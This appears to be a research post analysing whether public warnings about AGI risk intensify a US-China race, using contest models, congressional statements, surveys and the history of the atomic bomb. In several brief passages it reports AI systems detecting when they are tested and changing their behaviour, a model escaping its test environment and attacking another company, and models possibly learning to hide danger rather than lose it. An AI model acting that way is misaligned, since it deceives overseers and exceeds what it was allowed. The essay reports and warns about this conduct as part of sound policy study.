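Karnofsky says he has seen this happen in "multiple significant instances" but gives no examples, so nobody can check them. There was a public example at the June 2025 hearing on AI and China, where a congressman took a warning about superintelligence as a reason to win the race. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024) offers weaker evidence. It reports that in role-play games about advanced AI, players in government roles tended to concentrate on competition with China. But they were acting out their idea of a government, which may be a stereotype.

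Samm Sacks, a senior fellow at the think tank New America, told Transformer about an open secret in Washington: "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done". If she is right, people who want officials to act on AI risk have a reason to mention China, and may deliberately encourage officials to see AI as a competition because it gets them a meeting.

### What Karnofsky would rather people heard

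Karnofsky is wary of telling people only that AI will be hugely important, perhaps soon, or only that it is dangerous, without much explanation of how. Both messages can start a race, because calling AI dangerous implies that it is powerful. A vague warning can also fail later. If people expect AI to misbehave in obvious ways, then once such misbehaviour becomes rarer, they may decide that the problem is solved and it is time to go full speed ahead.

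The message he most wants to spread is that misaligned AI could turn against all humans, including the people who built it. This risk gives even the likely winner of a race a reason to go slowly. He wants people to understand how training could produce goals that lead an AI to do this, because otherwise the idea sounds like lazily treating a machine as a person.

Karnofsky also wants people to know that evidence of safety can mislead. He compares this to the cyclist Lance Armstrong, who seemed unusually clean during a crackdown on drugs because he was unusually good at hiding his doping. When Karnofsky wrote, he thought AI systems did not really deceive people in this way yet. Rendall and colleagues report that the most advanced systems can now often detect when somebody is testing them, and sometimes change their behaviour.

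His other messages are mostly recommendations. He says AI companies should show that a system is safe before they release it, and may have to put the public's interest ahead of profit in ways that ordinary companies don't. He would also like alignment research to carry more prestige.

Karnofsky accepts that these messages are harder to get across than a slogan. He wants listeners to understand the argument well enough to defend it in a detailed discussion, and he prefers repeated conversations with people who already trust the speaker to viral messages. He tried to follow similar rules in his earlier essay series, *The Most Important Century*. He chose a title about a century partly because it would not excite the people he worried about, discussed misaligned AI before saying how soon powerful AI might arrive, and accepted podcast invitations without seeking them. He does not claim to have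 got every trade-off right.

In Cold Takes, Karnofsky also mentions the argument that raising awareness has so far done more harm than good by drawing more investment into AI, but he disagrees. He thinks that without those efforts the world might have more time before dangerous AI arrives, but almost nobody would know about the risks or be working on them, which he considers worse. His foundation funded some of those efforts, so he isn't a neutral judge. Whether he is right depends on what governments and investors would have believed anyway.

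### How belief in a prize changes spending

Economists have a simple model of two sides competing for a prize, usually named after the economist Gordon Tullock. Each side's chance of winning is its share of the total spending. If one side spends x, the other spends y, and winning is worth V more than losing, the first side's average gain from competing is:

V × x / (x + y) − x

The first side raises its spending until one more unit would return exactly one unit, which happens when V × y / (x + y)² = 1. If the two sides are alike, x = y and the equation becomes V / (4x) = 1, so each side spends V / 4, a quarter of the contested value. *Delegation in Strategic Environments and Equilibrium Uniqueness* (2026) gives the same result for a prize worth 1.

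V is only the part of AI's value that depends on winning. Suppose AI is worth 100 to each side. Someone with the general-purpose view expects most of that value to come from using AI, whoever is ahead, so V is perhaps only 10. Someone with the decisive-prize view thinks the winner gets all 100, so V is 100.

| | General-purpose view | Decisive-prize view |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Most that AI can be worth to each side | 100 | 100 |
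| Part that depends on winning | 10 | 100 |
| Each side's spending | 2.5 | 25 |
| Average value left after spending | 92.5 | 25 |

If a warning doubles officials' estimate of AI's total value but they still think a tenth of it is contested, each side's spending rises from 2.5 to 5. If the warning instead persuades them that the winner takes everything, spending rises from 2.5 to 25. The race therefore depends most on how much officials think their country would lose by coming second, which is what the two views disagree about.

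It also matters who believes AGI is a decisive prize. *Guiding Worker Self-Selection in Crowdsourcing Contests* (2026), a paper about online competitions, gives a formula for how much each side spends when they value the prize differently. If Washington and Beijing both think 10 is at stake, they spend 5 in total. If Washington comes to think 100 is at stake, it spends about 8.3 and Beijing about 0.8, for a total of about 9. If Beijing then comes to share Washington's belief, the total jumps to 50, so most of the increase in this model comes when the second country adopts the belief.

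The formula assumes that each side knows what the other believes. If Washington wrongly thinks that Beijing also values the prize at 100, it will expect Beijing to spend 25, so its own best choice is to spend 25 as well. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh fears something similar from American talk about a Chinese race to superintelligence.

The model is crude in several ways:

- According to *The theory of contests*, a survey of the field, models like this usually assume that each side cares only about its average winnings minus its costs. Governments that are terrified of losing might spend more.
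- The quarter depends on how the odds respond to spending. If they depended on the square of each side's spending, so that a small lead counted for more, each side would spend half the contested value.
- Money spent on a race is pure waste in the model. In reality, data centres and trained engineers are useful to the loser too.
- Neither side can agree with the other to stop, and nobody can lose control of what they build.

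The first three affect the amounts more than the comparison between the two beliefs. The last leaves out the whole reason for the warning.

### Why a shared danger may not stop a race

Suppose officials accept both parts of the warning. They now think that whoever builds AGI has a 10 per cent chance of losing control of it, which would ruin both countries. In the contest model, they spend only slightly less, 22.5 instead of 25. The danger makes the prize worth 10 per cent less, but it gives neither side a reason to let the other win, because ruin is just as bad for Washington if Beijing causes it.

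The warning intensifies the race if each side thinks it is the more careful one. Suppose ruin is worth −200 to each side, and each puts its own chance of losing control at 10 per cent and its rival's at 30 per cent. Winning is worth 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 200 = 70, and losing is worth −0.3 × 200 = −60. The gap is 130, so each side spends 32.5, more than if nobody had mentioned the danger. Jack Clark of Anthropic reasoned this way at the June 2025 hearing, when he said America could manage misbehaving AI at home but not in China.

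Leopold Aschenbrenner made a related argument in *Situational Awareness*. As Rendall and colleagues quote him, America could "cash in" part of a healthy lead for extra safety work if necessary. They object that he assumes America would want to use its lead for safety and could reach superintelligence without China starting a war to prevent it. They add that an American monopoly could help a dictator at home.

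Some officials might understand the danger perfectly well and accept it rather than fall behind a rival, as Dan Hendrycks and his co-authors fear.

*The Manhattan Trap* (2025), by Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman, argues that a race makes strategic sense only if superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage and states know it. If states also believe that building it carries a 10 per cent chance of losing control and threatening human survival, each would prefer that both held back, but would still want to race if its rival did. Game theorists call this a trust dilemma, which has two stable outcomes, one in which both hold back and one in which both race. In a prisoner's dilemma, the only stable outcome is that both race, because each side does better by racing whatever the other does. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), by Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, also argues that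 self-interest could lead countries towards a moratorium.

In a trust dilemma, the US and China will each hold back only if they believe the warning and believe that the other side does too. A campaign that reaches officials in only one country may therefore teach them about the prize and the danger and still leave them racing.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three AI companies that compete for commercial leadership and would all be destroyed by a catastrophe. Each considers only its own share of the danger it creates. In the model, they race through the riskiest period, from AI that automates programming to AI that surpasses human scientists, in 18 months. A common limit on research would extend that period to 69 months and cut the chance of catastrophe from 75 per cent to about 4 per cent. The 75 per cent is an assumption taken from a scenario by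 the AI Futures Project.

Removing the contest for the prize before making the companies consider the whole danger closes more than 90 per cent of the gap between those two risks. Averaged over both orders of making these changes, the contest accounts for 65 per cent of the gap, or 44 per cent if the starting risk is 25 per cent. Part of this comes from how Gan set up the model, which assumed that the companies put half their computing power into research and adjusted how strongly they respond to the prize to match. Still, if the prize matters this much, a warning that makes people both fear AI more and want it more could easily do net harm.

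People in an experiment paid more attention to their rival than to the size of the danger. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired up participants and analysed the choices of 338 of them. In each round, a player chose either Safe development, which moved them one step forward, or Unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps and paid more. Unsafe choices raised the risk that a player who won or tied would suffer a setback, up to 10, 60 or 90 per cent depending on their group.

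Raising the maximum from 60 to 90 per cent made no detectable difference. Seeing the other player choose Unsafe raised the odds of an Unsafe choice by roughly 80 per cent in the fullest version of the analysis. Players who were behind also tended to take more risks, though the evidence is weaker. Fernández Domingos and Han had not planned either analysis in advance. The players risked only their own payment, so the results are not a forecast of how governments would treat the risk of extinction, but they fit the worry that fear of a rival is stronger than fear of the technology.

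### Twenty-one members of Congress

If Karnofsky is right, we should expect some people who take AGI seriously to talk only about winning. In January 2026 an independent writer looked for such people in Congress. The AI model Claude Sonnet 4.5 searched the web for each member's public statements on AI, and GPT-4o scored the statements for how seriously the member took AGI, how much they worried about a threat to humanity, and how much they focused on competition with China.

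Claude found no substantial quotations about AI for 151 members. The writer named 21 members who took AGI seriously and gave each a short label. By those labels, 7 spoke only or mainly about beating China, and the other 14 showed at least some concern about safety.

| | Only or mainly beating China | At least some concern about safety |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Republicans | 6 | 4 |
| Democrats, and the independent Bernie Sanders | 1 | 10 |

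Two-thirds is better than Karnofsky's story might suggest, but some of the labels are generous. Eric Burlison, a Missouri Republican, is on the list because he said AI would probably be one of the century's most consequential technologies, which someone who sees AI as a general-purpose technology could also say. Dan Crenshaw, a Texas Republican, counts as possibly cautious because he recorded a podcast with Eliezer Yudkowsky in 2023. Elissa Slotkin, a Michigan Democrat, is in the China group, although she compared AI with nuclear weapons and asked who should use it and under what rules. Reclassifying a few people would change the proportions substantially.

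The scores also can't show what caused either view, because they come from a single search and don't record what a member believed before hearing a warning, or whether the member heard one. Party predicts the split much better than anything else in the list. Six of the ten Republicans were in the China group, compared with one of the other eleven members, and Republicans may have worried more about China long before they thought about AGI. A member who privately fears losing control of AI may also talk about China in public because voters or donors like it.

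Warnings probably made two members of Congress more cautious. Debbie Wasserman Schultz, a Florida Democrat, mentioned warnings by experts who helped create the technology, and Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat, cited Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks who now warns about AI. Some of the most cautious members also had technical training. Beyer was studying for a master's degree in machine learning, Bill Foster is a physicist, and Ted Lieu has a computer science degree. Understanding the details may make people careful, as Karnofsky hopes, or cautious people may be more likely to study them.

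Bruce Westerman, an Arkansas Republican, is the clearest case of someone who heard about the danger and still wanted to race. He said humankind might have been "better off if we didn't discover this", then said there was definitely a race to see who would win AI.

### What experiments have tested

A direct test would give a warning about AGI to a random half of a group, and then ask everyone whether their country should race to build it. Nobody seems to have published one. GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations* reports the closest thing, a survey experiment on Americans in 2018. GovAI, the Centre for the Governance of AI, told all its respondents that an AI arms race between the United States and China was beginning. It then showed some of them one of three short articles:

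- One argued that America should invest heavily to stay ahead of China, and quoted a national security official.
- Another warned that the arms race could increase the risk of a catastrophic war, and quoted Elon Musk.
- The last gave the same warning, but quoted Stephen Hawking on using AI for the good of all people.

GovAI then asked whether America should invest more in military AI even if that made the arms race worse, and whether it should cooperate with China even if that meant giving up some advantages. The articles mostly had little effect on the answers, but the Musk article cut agreement with more military investment by 27 per cent.

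This is mildly good news for people who warn about races, because a warning about danger made respondents less keen to compete. But the Hawking article made the same point about war and had no clear effect. Three articles and two questions make six comparisons. If the articles had no effect and the comparisons were independent, at least one would still be significant at the 5 per cent level about a quarter of the time. The warnings were also about war, not about AGI or a permanent lead, so they didn't cover the kind of prize that worries Karnofsky.

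Other studies have tested warnings about extinction, but they measured worry or willingness to act. According to *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), Hoes and Gilardi found that people who read about existential risk became more concerned about catastrophe without becoming less concerned about present harms. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans in October 2025. Each person saw 15 sets of four messages and picked the most and least compelling in each set. Messages about jobs and children did best, and those about existential risk did worst overall. This method only ranks messages against one another, so the lowest-ranked might still persuade some people.

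Warnings also seem least persuasive when they rely on authority. In 2024 AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* compared several arguments for AI risk, and the appeal to expert opinion changed people's estimates least. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports a similar result among conservatives in focus groups, where people turned a dial to show their reactions to a script. The July 2026 script cited warnings by Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, which liberals found fairly convincing but conservatives did not.

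In August, Engagious replaced the three executives with the story of the OpenAI model that had escaped its test environment and attacked another company, Hugging Face. The story persuaded far more people. Most had not heard of the incident, and many were horrified. Several brought up *The Terminator*, *2001: A Space Odyssey* and other films about machines turning on people. Karnofsky had noticed that such films make the danger familiar but also make it sound like fiction, and a real case seems to have made it sound less like fiction.

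In the Engagious groups, conservatives worried more than liberals that China would get hold of chips and use them against the United States. Some conservative men feared that if America regulated itself, nothing would make China do the same, but most of those men supported a binding international agreement. So some people who heard both parts of the warning and worried about China still wanted a treaty. However, the groups were small, there was no comparison group, and the script argued for regulation.

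Ordinary Americans also seem less eager to race than officials. Pew Research Center (2026) surveyed US adults in June and found that 43 per cent thought it extremely or very important for America to lead the world in AI, including 54 per cent of Republicans and 34 per cent of Democrats. In Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety*, a majority of voters polled in April 2026 preferred stricter rules, even if China might take the lead. A warning that makes voters cautious could therefore make a security official more competitive, but no experiment has compared how the two groups respond.

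### Can a warning leave out the prize?

"AI is powerful" is the simplest message and the easiest to turn into an argument for racing, because it contains no reason to wait. Unless the speaker adds something to it, the message promotes AI.

The effect of warning that AI is dangerous depends on what kind of danger the listener imagines. Someone who imagines a weapon will want their own country to have it and its enemies not to. Trippenbach and colleagues found that messages about weapons of mass destruction appealed mainly to Trump voters and the oldest respondents, which they attributed to a concern with security. Those listeners might well support rules, but they also seem the most likely to want to stay ahead.

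The warning that the builder may lose control too is the best of the three warnings, because it makes AGI a less attractive prize. But it still implies that AGI would be enormously powerful, since a weaker AI couldn't defeat all of humanity. A listener who expects their own side to keep control still has a very good reason to race.

Campaigners could talk about jobs and children instead, as Trippenbach and colleagues recommend. That would not present AGI as a prize, and it might well produce support for regulation. But Karnofsky thinks that easy, agreeable versions of the message are not enough. People who fear AI because it might take their job have no particular reason to care whether a company can control its next model, and a government could offer them retraining and keep racing.

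Warning about real incidents may be a better compromise. When a company's own model breaks into somebody else's computers, listeners learn that developers can lose control of their models, but they don't hear that the winner of the race will rule the world. House Democrats responded to the summer's break-ins by asking for regulation and did not mention China. The approach has a weakness that Karnofsky predicted. If companies train their models until such incidents stop, people may conclude that the danger has gone, even if the models have only become better at hiding it.

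### Does talk of extinction serve the industry?

Some critics think warnings about extinction are meant to help AI companies. *AGI Hype*, an essay on LessWrong, argues that AGI is a marketing story, a way to raise money and a distraction for lawmakers. By its reasoning, if AGI never arrives and lawmakers have spent their time on it, companies can sell ordinary AI with few rules on copyright, transparency or the concentration of power. If AGI does arrive, nobody knows what will happen to the companies anyway. Policies aimed at AGI are therefore the industry's best bet. The essay adds that fear of AGI increases support for regulation, but governments then put safety second because they see AGI as a strategic asset.

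Salvaggio's *Most Researchers Do Not Believe AGI Is Imminent* (2025) similarly criticizes politicians who adopt the companies' promises. He notes that the meaning of AGI shifted during Ezra Klein's interview with Ben Buchanan, from a system that could do anything a person can do at a computer to one that could replace people in demanding jobs. A vague term lets a company claim progress towards AGI whatever it has built. His argument that AGI is far away has held up less well. It relies on a survey of 475 AI researchers, most of whom doubted that scaling up existing methods would be enough, and AI has improved a great deal since then.

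The claim that warnings drew in the money is harder to support. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) offers a simpler explanation, that ChatGPT attracted the investment and the investment then made more people worry about where AI was heading. AI companies' current revenue from customers fits this explanation. Hoes and Gilardi's experiment is also evidence against the idea that talk of extinction distracts people from present harms, but it tested individual readers, and lawmakers have much less time and attention to divide among issues.

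The critics have a stronger case about the belief that AGI is a decisive prize. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* argues that describing AGI as a tool of global dominance justifies enormous investment and lets companies shape the rules that govern them. Its example is Stargate, a 500-billion-dollar data-centre project that Trump endorsed. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* quotes a 2025 announcement in which Senator Ted Cruz used the same idea to oppose regulation. He said the way to beat China was to "outrace them in innovation", not to burden developers with European-style rules.

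An AI company can profit from claiming that its product will be immensely powerful, or that China might build it first. It gains much less from claiming that it might lose control of what it builds, since that is an argument for inspecting the company or shutting it down. When company leaders make all three claims, their self-interest is a reason to discount the first two more than the third.

None of this settles whether AGI is near. One reader of *AGI Hype* replied that he expects AGI soon and would still expect it even if every executive who agreed with him were lying. He wanted people to stop building AI because it might kill everyone, and he complained that policymakers and funders ignored this conclusion.

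## How much does safety messaging add to each belief?

Whether a warning about AGI does more harm than good depends on how many people change their minds because of it and on what they do next. For any message and any belief, we can write:

harm = n × r × E

benefit = n × c × A

- n is the number of people who hold the belief because of the message and would not have held it otherwise. This is the message's marginal effect.
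- r is the share of those people who respond by racing, and E is the extra effort each of them adds to the race.
- c is the share who respond with caution, and A is what each cautious person achieves, in the same units as E.

Some people will do neither, so r and c need not add up to 1.

Because n appears in both lines, it determines how much a message matters but not whether it does good or harm. So the claim that warnings do harm by spreading the decisive-prize view holds only if warnings change many minds about the prize and the people who respond by racing do more damage than those who respond with caution can offset.

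### A worked example

As an invented example, suppose a campaign warns 100 officials about AGI. Without it, 95 of them would have come to see AI as an important general-purpose technology, and with it 96 do, so the campaign has changed one mind. It has changed 20 minds about whether AGI is a decisive prize, since 10 officials would have come to see it that way without the campaign and 30 do after it.

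If a third of those 20 respond by racing and the rest with caution, the campaign produces about 7 racers and 13 cautious people. It does net good if a racer and a cautious person have equally large effects, but net harm if each racer does more than about twice as much harm as each cautious person does good. In general, the break-even ratio is c / r, the number of cautious people divided by the number of racers, so it would be 1 if half of them raced and 9 if only a tenth did.

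Racers could easily count for more than that. A defence official with a budget can start a programme without asking many people, while a treaty needs approval from a legislature and a foreign government. One country's racing also makes its rivals more likely to race, as Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue, so E should include some of their effort. But a cautious president could outweigh a department of racers.

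The result also depends on how long the message makes a difference. Suppose the effects last five years, each cautious person achieves 1 unit a year and each racer adds 3. The campaign may have told officials something they would never otherwise have heard, or something AI companies would have told them a year later anyway.

| What would have happened without the campaign | Harm | Benefit | Net |
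| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Officials never hear of the prize or the danger | 105 | 65 | −40 |
| They hear of the prize a year later, but never of the danger | 21 | 65 | +44 |
| They hear of both a year later | 21 | 13 | −8 |

If the officials would soon have heard of the prize anyway, the campaign causes only one year of racing. Its benefit can last longer, because the companies might not have mentioned the danger. The net figure of +44 is probably too low, since officials who heard only about the prize would be more likely to race than officials who heard both parts. But if they would soon have heard both, the campaign only makes the same effects begin a year earlier, which is a small net harm because the racers are heavily funded.

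### What surveys and campaigns show

Campaigners have measured c better than any other quantity in the calculation. ControlAI (2026) reports that its staff often meet lawmakers who have never heard of the risks of superintelligence, and that about half of the British lawmakers they brief go on to support the campaign. In *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?*, lgonza and a co-author put the figure at about 48.5 per cent among politicians who did not already support the campaign. By May 2026, after more than 160 meetings, 125 members of the British parliament and the devolved legislatures had signed a statement saying that superintelligent AI "would compromise national and global security" and that the government should regulate the most powerful systems.

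The two writers belong to a group that works with ControlAI, and they recommend giving it more money. Signing is also easy for a politician. Even so, real politicians responded to a warning with caution.

Nobody seems to have checked what the politicians who didn't sign concluded. If one in ten of the briefed politicians came away wanting to race, c / r would be nearly 5, and the warnings would do good unless racers were very powerful. If all the non-signers wanted to race, the ratio would be just under 1. Few British politicians could start a crash programme to build AGI, so E is probably small in Britain. The same briefing is riskier in Washington, where ControlAI had by then met 18 members of Congress and staff at more than 90 congressional offices.

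Warnings have less effect on people who already have a considered opinion. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* reports a 2025 survey in which AI experts read articles about safety. Their concern rose slightly, but too little to show that the articles made a difference. Reading an article is also a weaker test than a meeting that ends with a request to sign something. Still, safety messaging probably has a much larger effect on lawmakers who have never heard of superintelligence than on experts.

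Some evidence suggests that people can see AI as dangerous and still want more of it. Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *Beyond Killer Robots*, surveyed 9,000 people in nine countries, including the United States and China, about six military uses of AI. Each extra point of perceived AI risk on a seven-point scale was associated with 0.10 points more support for these uses, although they had predicted less support. They suggest that some people see military AI as a strategic necessity because AI is dangerous.

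The association is small, and the survey can't show that the fear caused the support. The association between perceived benefits and support was more than four times as large. People who trusted international rules also supported military AI more, again contrary to the researchers' prediction. Some respondents may just tend to give high answers to everything. The result still counts against assuming that a frightened audience will be cautious.

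### Ordinary rivalry can drive a race by itself

Governments can race without believing that AGI is a decisive prize. In June 2026 the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that America's "biggest risk" on AI was China getting ahead. Two days later, the chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee called the US a "superhero" and China a "supervillain", according to *US is 'superhero', China 'supervillain' in global AI contest, American officials warn* (2026). Neither statement depends on a belief about AGI. If ordinary rivalry would have produced a race anyway, warnings about AGI contributed less to it.

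That is a good reason to lower the estimate of harm, but a race can still intensify. In the Tullock contest model, each side spends ten times as much when it thinks all of AI's value depends on winning as when it thinks only a tenth does. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say racing to AGI means refusing almost anything that slows your own development and trying to slow everyone else's. But an official who wants American companies to sell more AI has a reason to accept some delay, because customers want products they can trust.

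Existing rivalry also makes warnings more dangerous, because an official who already regards China as the opponent has an obvious use for the claim that AGI could bring lasting dominance. So ordinary competition makes warnings less responsible for starting a race, but it probably raises r among the people who hear them.

### AI companies would have spread the idea anyway

As early as 2017, Sam Altman described a Chinese AGI project to American intelligence officials. Company leaders have since made similar arguments in public. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that OpenAI has cited the race with China in arguing against rules on copyrighted material. In a December 2025 statement to the Senate, Chhabra (2025), a former White House official who had joined Anthropic, listed the race to build the most powerful models as the first of three dimensions of competition with China. He wanted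 American developers to "remain dominant".

The companies also have far more access to governments than campaigners do. In Britain, lgonza counted at least 530 meetings about AI between ministers and the industry or its supporters from late 2024 to the end of 2025, compared with about one for ControlAI. Most of those meetings were presumably about investment and ordinary products, but a company that wanted to present AGI as a decisive prize had many opportunities to do so.

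If officials would have heard about the prize from companies anyway, safety warnings change fewer minds about it. The warnings are also more useful, because companies have less reason to dwell on losing control. The net effect for this case in the table is +44.

But officials often discount what companies tell them, as one did with Altman's account. When a scientist with nothing to sell says that AGI could overpower everyone, the company's claim about power becomes easier to believe. Independent warnings could therefore help spread the decisive-prize view even if every official had already heard it from a company. This is a serious problem for the view that the companies' lobbying makes warnings harmless.

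### Demonstrations persuade more than arguments

Officials may change their minds when they see what AI can do, and arguments may hardly matter. Anthropic's Mythos model did more to bring about government testing than years of essays. In May 2026, Axios' *AI+ Government* quoted lawmakers who wrote that the lesson of Mythos was "not limited to cybersecurity or to just one company" and that agencies had to be ready to recognise important new abilities as they appear.

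A demonstration shows what a system can do now, but people still need arguments to conclude that progress will speed itself up, that a lead will last or that the builder will keep control. *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* describes a congressional briefing held while a developer was limiting a new model to selected customers because it appeared able to hack banks and government agencies. Eli Crane, an Arizona Republican and former Navy SEAL, asked the panel whether the AI race might be "engineering our own destruction". The panel included Mark Beall, who had warned Congress about superintelligence the year before. We can't tell how much the model and the warnings each contributed to Crane's question.

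*Warning shots* argues that people need not wait for a catastrophe, since governments grasped the power of nuclear weapons before anyone had set one off. Britain and the United States did, but the Soviet Union did not put enormous resources into a bomb until after Hiroshima. Demonstrations probably raise n more than arguments do, but the arguments officials hear around the same time may have more influence on whether they race or act cautiously.

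### The two beliefs shade into each other

An exact count of who holds which belief may be impossible. Beall (2025) tried harder than most to separate the two beliefs in his written statement for the June 2025 hearing. He wanted America to dominate the commercial race through adoption, deregulation and acceleration. The race to superintelligence, he wrote, "cannot be won – only survived", and might require a treaty with China. Dusty Johnson still took the testimony as a reason to win.

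Beall's two recommendations are also in tension, because the same companies and chips serve both races. A government that removed every obstacle to commercial AI would probably bring superintelligence closer.

Belief can be a matter of degree, measured by the share of AI's value an official thinks depends on winning. Suppose officials on both sides of the contest model value AI at 100 and think 10 of that depends on winning. Each side spends a quarter of what it thinks is at stake, or 2.5. If a warning raises the amount they think is at stake to 15, each side's spending rises by half, to 3.75, even though nobody has adopted the decisive-prize view. If the warning instead convinces them that AI is 5 per cent more valuable overall, with a tenth still at stake, spending rises only to about 2.6.

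The charge that warnings feed a race still stands even though the boundary between the two beliefs is blurred. The blurring suggests that counting converts understates the effect of warnings, because small changes in many people's opinions can matter as much as a few full conversions.

### Early warnings may have shaped the companies

The companies that promote the decisive-prize view today got some of their ideas from people who worried about AGI. Altman wrote in 2023 that Eliezer Yudkowsky had done more than anyone else to accelerate AGI, by getting many people interested in it, helping DeepMind get funding and influencing the decision to start OpenAI. Altman may have enjoyed teasing Yudkowsky, who had long warned that such companies could kill everyone.

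The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* makes a similar argument about American policy towards China. It says that some of the ideas behind the policy came indirectly from Nick Bostrom's early papers on openness in AI development, and that Miles Brundage, Shahar Avin and Jack Clark drew attention to computing power in their 2018 report on malicious uses of AI. In 2021 and 2022, general concern about misuse became concern about China, including the fear that it would reach AGI first.

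The order of events doesn't prove that the early papers caused the later policy. There were military reasons to restrict China's access to chips, and the policy's designers could have worked out for themselves that AI needs computing power. Somebody would probably have tried to build AGI even if nobody had warned about it. In 1965, I. J. Good gave a reason to hurry, and the success of neural networks after 2012 would have revived the ambition.

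But this objection does change how we should read the worked example. The 10 officials who would have believed in the prize "anyway" may owe that belief to earlier warnings, passed on by companies. One more warning today could have a small effect because the first warnings had such a large one. Holden Karnofsky still thinks those early efforts were worthwhile. Someone who disagrees with him about that could still favour speaking out now, because silence wouldn't undo what the companies have learned.

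### The physicists and the atomic bomb

The history of the atomic bomb is a test of how much warnings add. In *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, Ord (2022) notes that scientists in many countries knew in advance that the bomb might have tremendous implications. Physicists openly discussed the possibility of a weapon in 1939, after German chemists reported splitting uranium, but their governments mostly did little.

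The physicist Leo Szilard and Albert Einstein tried to change that with a letter to President Roosevelt of 2 August 1939. They warned that a chain reaction in uranium might lead to "extremely powerful bombs" and that Germany could be working on such bombs. According to the Department of Energy's *Einstein's Letter (1939)*, Roosevelt's friend Alexander Sachs presented the letter on 11 October. Roosevelt was noncommittal that day, but he set up a committee after they met again the next morning. The committee first spent money in February 1940, and the amount was 6,000 dollars, according to the Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*.

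Historians disagree about how much the letter mattered. The Nuclear Museum calls it "vital" because it led to the committee. Wellerstein (2014), in *A bomb without Einstein?*, thinks the bomb might have arrived at about the same time without it. He points out that Roosevelt had already heard about fission, and that by early 1941 the committee had failed to persuade the officials running American war research that a bomb was worth building. The American government later included the letter in many early copies of its official account of the project, because a famous pacifist's approval made the bomb look more justified. This probably made the letter more famous than its effect deserved.

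The stronger push came from Britain. In March 1940 two refugee physicists, Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, calculated that about one pound of uranium-235, the rare form of the metal that sustains an explosive chain reaction, would be enough for a bomb. Frisch and Peierls (1940) asked officials to keep their memorandum secret because any rumour "may set a German scientist thinking along the right lines", a risk Bostrom would later call an attention hazard. They also urged Britain to start production as soon as possible so that it could threaten to retaliate. Their estimate was far too low, which made the bomb look easier to build than it was. A bare sphere of uranium-235 needs about 50 kilograms to explode.

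The British government set up the MAUD Committee to study the idea. The MAUD Committee (1941) concluded that 25 pounds of uranium-235 would be as destructive as 1,800 tons of TNT, that a plant would cost about 5 million pounds, and that the material for a first bomb could be ready by the end of 1943. It judged that the weapon was likely to be decisive in the war. It added that the work would not be wasted even if the war ended before the bomb was ready, because every country would want such a weapon.

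A draft reached Vannevar Bush, who ran American war research, in July 1941. The Atomic Archive credits it with turning the American effort around, partly because Bush and Roosevelt trusted the British scientists. Bush described the findings to Roosevelt on 9 October, and the president told him to move as fast as possible but not to start production, according to the Department of Energy's *A Tentative Decision to Build the Bomb*. By spring 1942 the project had plenty of money but was short of time. Pearl Harbor explains part of the funding, but Roosevelt gave his instruction two months before the attack.

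Einstein and Szilard's letter and the MAUD report both said that a bomb was possible. The letter also named an enemy who might build it, and the report gave an amount of uranium, a price and a date. If officials respond to AGI as they did to these warnings, a general statement that AI is dangerous would do little to start a race, and a detailed path to superintelligence by a certain year would do much more. *Situational Awareness* is closer to the MAUD report than to the letter because it gives dated forecasts and calls for power stations.

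Rivals took each other's actions more seriously than their own scientists' arguments. In February 1941 the physicist Victor Maslov wrote to the Soviet defence minister in a last attempt to persuade him to start a weapons programme (*Letter from V.A. Maslov to People's Commissar of Defence of USSR*). Leading Moscow scientists had strongly criticised the idea, and he failed. A few months later Soviet spies reported that Britain and the United States were working on a bomb. According to Högselius and Klüppelberg's *Bomb Geographies*, these reports made the Kremlin more interested in what its physicists could do. An archive's introduction to a letter by Kurchatov, the physicist who led the Soviet project, dates Stalin's first, small programme to late 1942 or early 1943 and credits both the spies and the scientists.

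Something similar may have happened in Germany. According to Literary Hub's *Inside the International Race to Invent the Atomic Bomb*, the physicist Werner Heisenberg later said that concern about an American bomb had changed the Nazi government's view of nuclear physics. But Germany decided against a crash programme in 1942, and the Americans kept racing for three more years after their rival had dropped out. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists quotes Einstein as saying that he "would have never lifted a finger" had he known that the Germans would fail to build a bomb.

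The comparison with AI has limits. Physicists could calculate how much energy a bomb would release and reasonably estimate how much uranium it needed, but nobody can calculate how far ahead an AI developer must be to dominate the world, or whether any lead would be enough. The MAUD Committee also promised victory in a war Britain was already fighting, which is a much smaller claim than lasting dominance.

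The scientists who approached their governments about an atomic bomb in 1939 and 1940 wanted them to start work on uranium, whereas many people who warn about AGI want governments to prevent it. The scientists' case is therefore good evidence that expert warnings can change what officials believe, but poor evidence of how many officials will respond to a warning that racing to build AGI could mean losing control of it.

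### Who is left to tell?

As more people come to believe in the prize, fewer remain who could learn of it from a warning, and more already believe in it and might become more cautious. This could reverse whether a warning does more harm or good. Suppose, for example, that two-thirds of existing believers race, because most of them heard about the prize without the danger. A warning persuades a tenth of those racers to be cautious, and a third of the people it newly convinces start to race.

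| Among 100 officials | Few have heard of the prize | Most have heard of it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Already believe in the prize | 10 | 60 |
| Existing believers who race | 7 | 40 |
| Newly convinced by the warning | 20 | 9 |
| New racers | 7 | 3 |
| Existing racers who become cautious | 0.7 | 4 |
| Net change in racers | +6.3 | −1 |

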